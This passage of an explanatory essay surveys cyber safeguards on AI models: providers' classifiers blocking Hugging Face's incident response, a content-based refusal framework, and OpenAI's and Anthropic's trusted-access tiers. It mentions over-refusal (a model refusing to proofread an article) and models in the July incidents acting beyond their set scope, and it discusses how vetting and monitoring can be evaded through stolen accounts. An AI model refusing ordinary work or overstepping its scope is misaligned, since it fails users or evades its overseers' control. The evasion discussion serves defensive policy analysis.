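The problem drew wide attention after the July intrusion at Hugging Face. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its AI-based monitoring detected the intruders, and staff then tried to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. They started with leading commercial models, but the analysis required submitting large amounts of real attack commands and exploit code, which the providers' safeguards blocked. The company wrote that these safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

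The staff switched to the open-weight GLM-5.2 and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. AI analysis let them finish in hours a job that would usually take days. Because they ran the model themselves, the attackers' data, and the credentials mentioned in it, never left the company.

Hugging Face did not name the models that failed. Fortune (2026) refers to a single model from a leading US company, while *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, names Claude Opus and Fable. If DeepLearning.AI is right, the block may well have come from Anthropic's classifiers. So the case is good evidence that safeguards can lock out the victim of an attack, but weaker evidence about refusal training.

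Hugging Face used Z.ai's own release of GLM-5.2, not a version with its refusal training removed. In CAISI's tests, that release had refused most openly malicious requests. It probably processed the logs because no classifier was screening requests to it and the job had no malicious purpose.

Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own hardware before an incident. A company that hosts AI models can do this more easily than a hospital's security team can. Hugging Face also wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures" on commercial models.

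### Why a stated purpose is a poor guide

An honest defender can only tell the model that their purpose is good, and a dishonest user can say the same thing just as easily. A model that believes such claims helps liars, as Claude did when the GTG-1002 operators posed as security testers, but one that distrusts them, as the 2024 models seem to have done, turns away people who are telling the truth. Changing how much a model trusts users reduces one of these errors and increases the other.

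A stated bad purpose is better evidence of intent than a stated good one, because few people falsely claim to mean harm. A model can therefore reasonably refuse someone who admits to planning a crime, while giving little weight to a user's claim to be preventing one.

### Judging the content of a request

In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) at Irregular propose judging requests by what the answer would accomplish rather than by the user's stated purpose. They had security experts rate sample requests while ignoring stated intent, and kept the five measures that best separated requests deserving different treatment.

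The table applies these measures to a harmless example. A user gives the model a document that sets out who can use which of a company's systems, and asks for a version that removes any access people don't need. Linder and colleagues rate the risk and frequency of this request, and the other three ratings follow from their definitions.

| Measure | What it estimates | Rating in the example |
|---|---|---|
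| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the answer would carry out | None or almost none |
| Offensive risk | How much harm that attack could do | Negligible |
| Technical complexity | How much expertise the answer involves | Routine work for someone with one to three years' experience |
| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve security | At least moderate |
| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often honest users ask for this | Occasional |

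Under the strictest example policy, a model answers only if the risk is low and the defensive benefit is at least moderate. It would help anyone with the permissions document. But it would refuse to convert a folder of photographs, because that has no defensive benefit. A developer would therefore have to apply such a policy only to security requests.

More permissive policies weigh all five measures. The underlying trade-off is roughly:

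*harm from answering ≈ increase in the chance that an attack succeeds × harm if it does*

*value of answering ≈ benefit to one defender × number of defenders who ask*

The more technically complex a request is, the more an expert answer adds to what a novice could do alone, whether the novice is attacking or defending. Frequency matters because refusing a request that thousands of defenders make every day harms defenders more than refusing one they rarely make.

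Hugging Face's request would probably have done well under this approach. Working out what an intruder did helps defenders a lot and contributes little to a new attack, even when the logs are full of exploit code. But an automated system would have to judge the task separately from the contents of the logs, which is harder than recognising exploit code.

The framework has no automatic way to assign ratings yet. The experts sometimes disagreed about complexity, and they judged frequency largely from their own careers. Like other safeguards on single requests, the framework can also miss an attack split across several requests. It makes a model more consistent, since the same request gets the same answer however the user introduces it, but a consistent policy can still be wrong. Ignoring purpose completely would also discard useful evidence when a user admits to a bad purpose.

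As one extension, the researchers suggest letting people do more as they prove more about who they are, which is how trusted access works.

### OpenAI's Daybreak programme

In December 2025 OpenAI announced that it would give customers working on defence tiered access to its models' cyber abilities. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example of the levels in place by May. A user asked for a working demonstration of a published flaw. The standard version of GPT-5.5 declined and offered defensive tools instead. Under trusted access, the same model wrote the demonstration, but it declined when the user asked to try it on a live system identified only by its address. GPT-5.5-Cyber prepared the attack and tested it on a practice copy. The request didn't show who owned the live system, so at the highest level OpenAI was relying on the customer to attack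 only systems they had permission to test.

In August OpenAI reorganised the scheme, now called Daybreak, into two tiers, Blue and Red. Blue removes the system-level screening around GPT-5.6 Sol. Red gives access to models that OpenAI has also trained to refuse less. The table gives OpenAI's completion rates for advanced requests with each version.

| Version | What OpenAI had relaxed | Advanced requests completed |
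|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | Nothing | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | System-level screening | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | Trained refusals, among other safeguards | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | Trained refusals, further than in GPT-5.5-Cyber | 95.0% |

The increase from 57.3% to 95.0% followed complaints from researchers that GPT-5.5-Cyber still refused too often. The test covers only the kinds of request that Sol's own training makes it refuse, which is why Blue looks almost useless in this table. OpenAI recommends Blue to most defenders because the company's usual screening can also block legitimate work such as investigating an intrusion. A customer in Hugging Face's position would probably need Blue rather than Red.

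A model that completes more requests is not always more useful. GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than Sol on a test of finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributes to its shorter, less detailed reports. But the chief technology officer of SpecterOps, a security company with early access, said GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to finish work that earlier models had not resolved after weeks of intermittent effort. OpenAI also used it to find a serious flaw in Chrome, which Google then fixed. OpenAI chose both examples, though outsiders can check that Google fixed the flaw.

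In return, customers accept monitoring as well as Daybreak's identity checks, approved-use limits, security keys and formal legal promises about the work. OpenAI warns that models with reduced safeguards "carry risks beyond standard model usage, whether from misuse or misalignment".

The programme has grown since August. In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for organisations that protect essential services. On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, at first only to selected customers in the Red tier. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), the model reproduced 1,724 flaws in Linux and built working exploits for 948 of them. GPT-5.6 Sol had managed 166 with the same software.

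OpenAI rates the new model's cyber ability as "Critical", the level above "High". In August, The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* reported that OpenAI had delayed Astra because it could not rule out that the model was Critical, but had released GPT-5.6-Cyber three days later because it judged that model to be below that level. By November, a Critical rating no longer stopped OpenAI from giving customers a model with specialised hacking training. OpenAI was relying on its other safeguards, including vetting users, so a vetting failure now matters more.

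### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic runs a similar scheme, the *Cyber Verification Program*. Until October 2026, Anthropic gave vetted users of its Opus and Sonnet models a single level of access, and gave a small group of organisations its more powerful Mythos models through Project Glasswing. The program now has three tiers, all of which include Mythos.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users |
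|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks that test an organisation's security | Organisations only | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised testing of critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations only | Up to 25 |

Individuals prove their identity with a government document and sometimes a live photograph. Organisations give their registration details. A company applying for the second tier must also show that it does this kind of work, for example through recognised accreditation, and attest to security measures such as background checks and controls on outgoing network traffic. Anthropic works with the US government to review every application for the top tier.

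Some activities remain off limits in every tier, including extortion, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious intent. Anthropic also requires customers to let it retain their data so it can look for misuse, although organisations that were already exempt can stay exempt for internal work.

The two companies relax different safeguards. An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes the benefit as "reduced blocking classifiers", and Anthropic warns approved users that the model itself may still refuse their requests. OpenAI's Red tier changes the model's training as well. Anthropic does not give completion rates for its tiers, so nobody can compare how much each company's customers gain.

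Anthropic has also tried giving defenders the results of a model's work without direct access to the model. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes when a user can prompt a model directly. In Claude Security, the company's scanning product, Mythos 5 examines a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs, but the customer can't ask it for an exploit. This protects against misuse better than a customer's promise not to misuse the model, but it suits routine scanning more than an investigation in which a defender keeps thinking of new questions.

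If a scheme requires approval, defenders need to get it before an attack. Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two days for the first tier and two weeks for the second, and reviews for the second are running late. The agents attacked Hugging Face for about three days. An organisation that applied after discovering such an attack might not get an answer until the attack was nearly over.

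### What does the work that refusals did

A model trained to refuse decides whether to answer each request. With trusted access, the company makes most of that decision beforehand, when it reviews a customer's application and judges the person and their work. The customer attests to how they will use the model, which replaces the model's guess about their purpose, and the company monitors for customers who break their promises. Refusals and classifiers remain, but they cover fewer requests.

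Someone who steals a trusted-access account bypasses the identity check because the account has already passed it. The account is also more useful to an attacker than an ordinary one, since GPT-5.6-Cyber completed about 63 times as many advanced requests as the standard model in OpenAI's test. Security keys make it much harder to steal a login with a fake web page, but they protect less against someone who has taken over the customer's computer or copied an API key.

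Anthropic therefore makes customers in the first tier replace their software keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December it will stop accepting long-lived keys from them. Under the weekly rule, a key stolen at a random moment would work for another three and a half days on average. That could be plenty of time for an attacker, since the ShinyHunters affiliates took tokens for more than 40 companies in 34 hours.

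A dishonest customer can pass the identity check with a real name. Suppose 10,000 people apply, ten of them mean harm and vetting catches nine. The tenth gets a model that seldom refuses, and only monitoring can catch them. Monitoring is harder here than on ordinary accounts because approved testers, like attackers, probe many systems quickly and for long periods. The sustained activity that exposed GTG-1002 might look normal for a testing firm. Legal promises probably deter a company with a reputation to lose more than they deter a front for a foreign intelligence service.

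Anthropic's grounds for rejecting applicants reflect some of these dangers. They include the risk that someone will divert the model's abilities to another use and the risk that local law will force an organisation to hand over its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These rules will exclude some honest defenders because of where they work, and an open-weight model may be their only alternative.

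Vetting users does not protect against a model that misbehaves on its own. OpenAI's own staff ran the Hugging Face test, for a legitimate purpose they had no need to lie about. OpenAI strongly encourages Daybreak customers to use auto-review but does not require it. Anthropic's rule about outgoing network traffic could help contain an agent, but it applies only to the two higher tiers.

Training may be a better answer to this problem. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the new model as trained to stay within the scope that researchers set, an ability that the models in the July incidents lacked. The best test will be how the model behaves in customers' work, where a task may prove impossible and nobody has designed the situation to check its restraint.

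### Fewer refusals or narrower access

Critics argue that refusals restrain defenders more than attackers. Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, points out that attackers can choose a model that doesn't refuse, while many defenders have to use commercial services. The software developer Simon Willison, in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (2026), sees a risk that limits meant to make people safer are having the opposite effect. Claude Fable 5 refused to proofread his article about the Hugging Face intrusion and passed him to a less capable model. When the US government restricted Fable 5, about 100 security researchers signed an open letter arguing that the restriction took the best models from defenders without removing any real risk.

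Andrew Ng (2026), in *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, accepts refusals of clearly criminal requests but would put more emphasis on responsible use because, as with a hammer, whether a model helps or harms depends mostly on the person using it. Trusted access fits this view well because it identifies each user. Ng also wants capable open-weight models to stay available, which conflicts with identifying users because those models don't require accounts.

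The case for restricting access starts from how much harm a single user could do. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reports that OpenAI initially limited GPT-6 Cyber to a few customers because of concerns that it could make attacks much more powerful if misused. The OECD's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber, Raising Dual-Use AI Cybersecurity Risks* (2026), an AI-generated entry that does not represent the organisation's official views, raises a similar concern about the August model. Misuse records partly support this concern, because most known attackers chose commercial models even though open-weight ones were available.

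Much of the disagreement is about how far the restricted model is ahead of what an attacker can download. Refusing a defender achieves almost nothing if the two are about equal, but if the restricted model is well ahead, wide access could give attackers abilities they would otherwise have to wait for. A few months can make a large difference, since GPT-6 Cyber built almost six times as many Linux exploits as Sol, which OpenAI had released about five months earlier. But a lead can also close quickly, and Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5 within about six months.

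OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", a limited time to strengthen systems before advanced hacking abilities spread. That argument supports giving vetted defenders broad access now, provided they can repair flaws as fast as the models find them. Mozilla began fixing Firefox soon after OpenAI reported 81 serious flaws in it. Many open-source projects depend on volunteers and can't respond so quickly. Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits to help secure such projects, but maintainers still need time to check each repair. Some may not finish before attackers can find the same flaws with a downloaded model.
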